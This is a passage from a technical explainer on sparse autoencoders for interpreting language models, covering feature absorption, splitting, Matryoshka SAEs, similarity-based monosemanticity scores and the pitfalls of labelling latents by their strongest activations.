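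GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would produce. Finding an irreducible arrangement of activations therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and they don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. There may not be many, or most may have more than two dimensions.

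### Why sparsity creates exceptions

The SAEs used to find these circles can also produce features with exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE latent for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words beginning with "s". It was active for most such words but not for "short", even though the model could identify that word's first letter. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. They call this *feature absorption* and describe the resulting latents as "gerrymandered".

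Absorption happens when one feature implies another. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors representing the general feature (the *parent*) and the specific feature (the *child*). The activations are f₁ for most words beginning with "s" and f₁ + f₂ for "short". An SAE could use one latent for each direction, so that "short" activates both. It could instead switch off the parent latent for "short" and use the child latent to add both directions.

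Chanin and colleagues describe everything between these two solutions with a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- The parent latent reads f₁ − δf₂ and adds f₁.
- The child latent reads f₂ and adds f₂ + δf₁.

For "short", the parent latent has an activity of 1 − δ and the child latent has an activity of 1. Together they rebuild

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

so the reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. The average total activity is

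p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ is the probability that only the parent is. This falls as δ rises, so the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. In the team's toy experiment, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Full absorption reduces the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned this solution. When the features were independent, it recovered them all correctly.

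The colours in the running example aren't related in this way, but we can add a child by supposing that all emeralds are green. After absorption, the latent that a researcher would label "green" represents "green but not an emerald". Together with the emerald latent, it contains the same information as separate latents for green and emerald, just as (g, d) contains the same information as (c, d). A linear decoder can keep an SAE from replacing colour with grue, but it doesn't prevent absorption, because green can be recovered by adding the two latents. The penalty then favours "green but not an emerald". Minimising description length would lead to the same choice, since separate on-off codes for the latents take 1.01 bits with absorption and 1.10 without it, at the frequencies in the toy experiment.

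Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the child's presence reduced the parent latent's activity from 1.00 to 0.67. When the parent varied in strength, the parent latent's activity in the child's presence was 0.22 for a parent of normal strength and 0 for one at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. They also found absorption in a TopK-style SAE, where it frees some of the limited number of active latents for other features.

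### Measuring absorption and splitting

In Gemma-2-2B, the latent for words beginning with "s" had an F1 score of 0.81. A high F1 requires both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed cases). The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter, about a fifth of the "s" latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe.

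To count such cases, they identify the main latents for a letter. They then look for words that all of these latents miss but the linear probe classifies correctly, and measure the effect of switching off each of the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

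Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and it varied so much between letters and SAEs that no single rate is very informative. The measure undercounts absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It doesn't apply beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

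SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version of the test that avoids this last restriction. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of switching latents off (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). This gives weaker evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which matters because spelling is only one kind of hierarchy.

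*Feature splitting* is related but often harmless. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and words beginning with a capital "L". Both are easy to describe, and together they cover the letter. To detect splitting, they trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and checked whether an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For "l", the second latent raised it by about 0.08, and later ones added less than 0.01 each.

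A large SAE might split punctuation into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. This is more of a problem if the model itself uses the general concept. SAEs can also merge independent features, so that there is a latent for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) estimates this kind of merging by finding the most similar other direction for each latent and averaging the similarities. A high average suggests that several latents contain the same information.

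### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train an SAE to rebuild the activations several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds the errors from all these attempts:

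L = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², over the chosen sizes m,

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. They also use a method of limiting activity and an extra term that ordinary SAEs share.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary in the toy experiment contains only the parent latent. When the child is present, a normal parent latent reconstructs f₁ and leaves a squared error of 1, while an absorbed parent latent is inactive and leaves an error of 2. Absorption saves one unit of activity but adds one unit of error, so it lowers the loss only if the weight on activity, λ, is greater than 1. In an ordinary SAE, any positive λ is enough.

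Bussmann and colleagues generated toy data from a tree of features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents switched off when their children were present, but in a Matryoshka SAE they stayed on. The researchers also trained ordinary SAEs of different sizes on a small language model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

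On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption and less similar directions than ordinary SAEs, but slightly larger reconstruction errors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also reduced splitting in SAEBench, and that their performance improved or stayed stable in larger dictionaries. According to the same paper, nesting doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful features in every training run.

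Nesting may also lose detail. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different outcome that they also call absorption, in which a single parent latent replaces its children altogether. In their model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the direction that all the children share and rᵢ is specific to one child. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If k children are present, using a latent for each costs λk, where λ is the penalty for every active latent. Using only the parent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so the parent is cheaper when

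λ > α²k/(k − 1).

Suppose the parent is "fruit" and α² is 0.5. The threshold is 1 if a text mentions two fruits and 0.67 if it mentions four. A latent for "fruit" isn't gerrymandered, but a dictionary with only that latent can't distinguish apples from pears. Zhang and colleagues argue informally that the threshold falls to α² in a Matryoshka SAE whose smallest dictionary already contains the parent. The penalty would then remove the details of individual fruits sooner.

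In simulated data, the formula predicted the change from children to parent to within 15% in all 30 settings, and trained SAEs roughly agreed with it in 12 of 16. The evidence from language models is less direct. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely the latents matched the shared direction of a family of words with how closely they matched the directions of its members. Across families set aside for testing, the results correlated with the theory's ordering at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, after correcting for family size. Random groups of words didn't produce correlations this strong. However, the team used a different statistic for each layer, and developed both after finding that their planned measure depended mostly on family size.

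### Scores based on similarity

Researchers who want to detect mixtures without labels can check whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a *monosemanticity score* by passing a large, varied set of images through a separate image encoder. Let sₙₘ be the similarity between the encoder's outputs for images n and m, and let aₙ be the unit's activity for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

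MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, over all pairs of different images.

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and gives the most weight to pairs of images that activate the unit strongly. If all pictures of dog heads have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, a unit that responds only to them scores 0.9. If car fronts are equally similar to one another but have a similarity of only 0.1 to dog heads, a unit that responds equally to both scores about 0.5.

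*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses this score to compare images and text in SAEs for vision-language models. Because these models divide a continuous image into patches, the study adds terms to the SAE's training that encourage features to be coherent in space and in meaning. In layer 15, the score was 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. The study concludes that SAEs find it harder to learn unified concepts from images. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise if patches of one object are less alike than different uses of one word.

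This measure uses the encoder's similarity values as its standard. Suppose the encoder gives a similarity of 1 to images that match in both colour and time, 0.5 to those that match in one, and 0 to those that match in neither. A detector for green then scores 0.75 and a detector for grue scores 0.5. If the encoder compared images by g and d instead, the scores would be reversed. An unfamiliar but unified concept, such as physical entropy, could also get a low score because its cases look different.

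The score can't reveal absorption either. Words that begin with "s" are no less alike when "short" is missing.

### What the strongest activations leave out

People often label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which can make a mixture look like a single concept. Suppose dog heads and car fronts are equally common, and a unit's activity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 for dog heads and from 0 to 0.8 for car fronts. Every image in the top 10% shows a dog's head, although half of the images that activate the unit show cars. With the similarities above, a score based only on the top 10% would be 0.9, while the monosemanticity score for the whole set would be 0.50.

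The same effect may explain why *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found recognisable themes in the top images for random directions. Even if a direction combines many features, a few of them may account for its most extreme values.

One solution is to sample images from the whole range of activity. If we divide the range into five equal parts, cars make up about 56% of the images in each of the lower four parts and none in the highest. A handful of examples from each part would probably be enough to notice them. Clustered compositional explanations similarly describe several ranges separately. The monosemanticity score also uses every image, but it gives more weight to strong activations, so cars would have little effect on the score if the unit's response to them were much weaker.

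Weak activations are harder to interpret, however. Some may be interference from other features, so a representative sample of activations could make almost any unit look like a mixture. Others have a role, as in partial absorption, where the parent latent is weakly active to correct the total. A researcher can try to tell the two apart by switching off the unit only when its activity is low and checking whether the model's output changes.

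Sampling the whole range still can't reveal an exception, because a missing case has no activation to sample. The latent for "s" could activate only on words that start with "s" and still miss "short". Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs tend to have latents with high precision and low recall, which look best in such samples. To find the gaps, a researcher needs an independent list of the cases that should activate the latent. Such a list is easy to make for first letters, but much harder for a feature such as deceptive behaviour.
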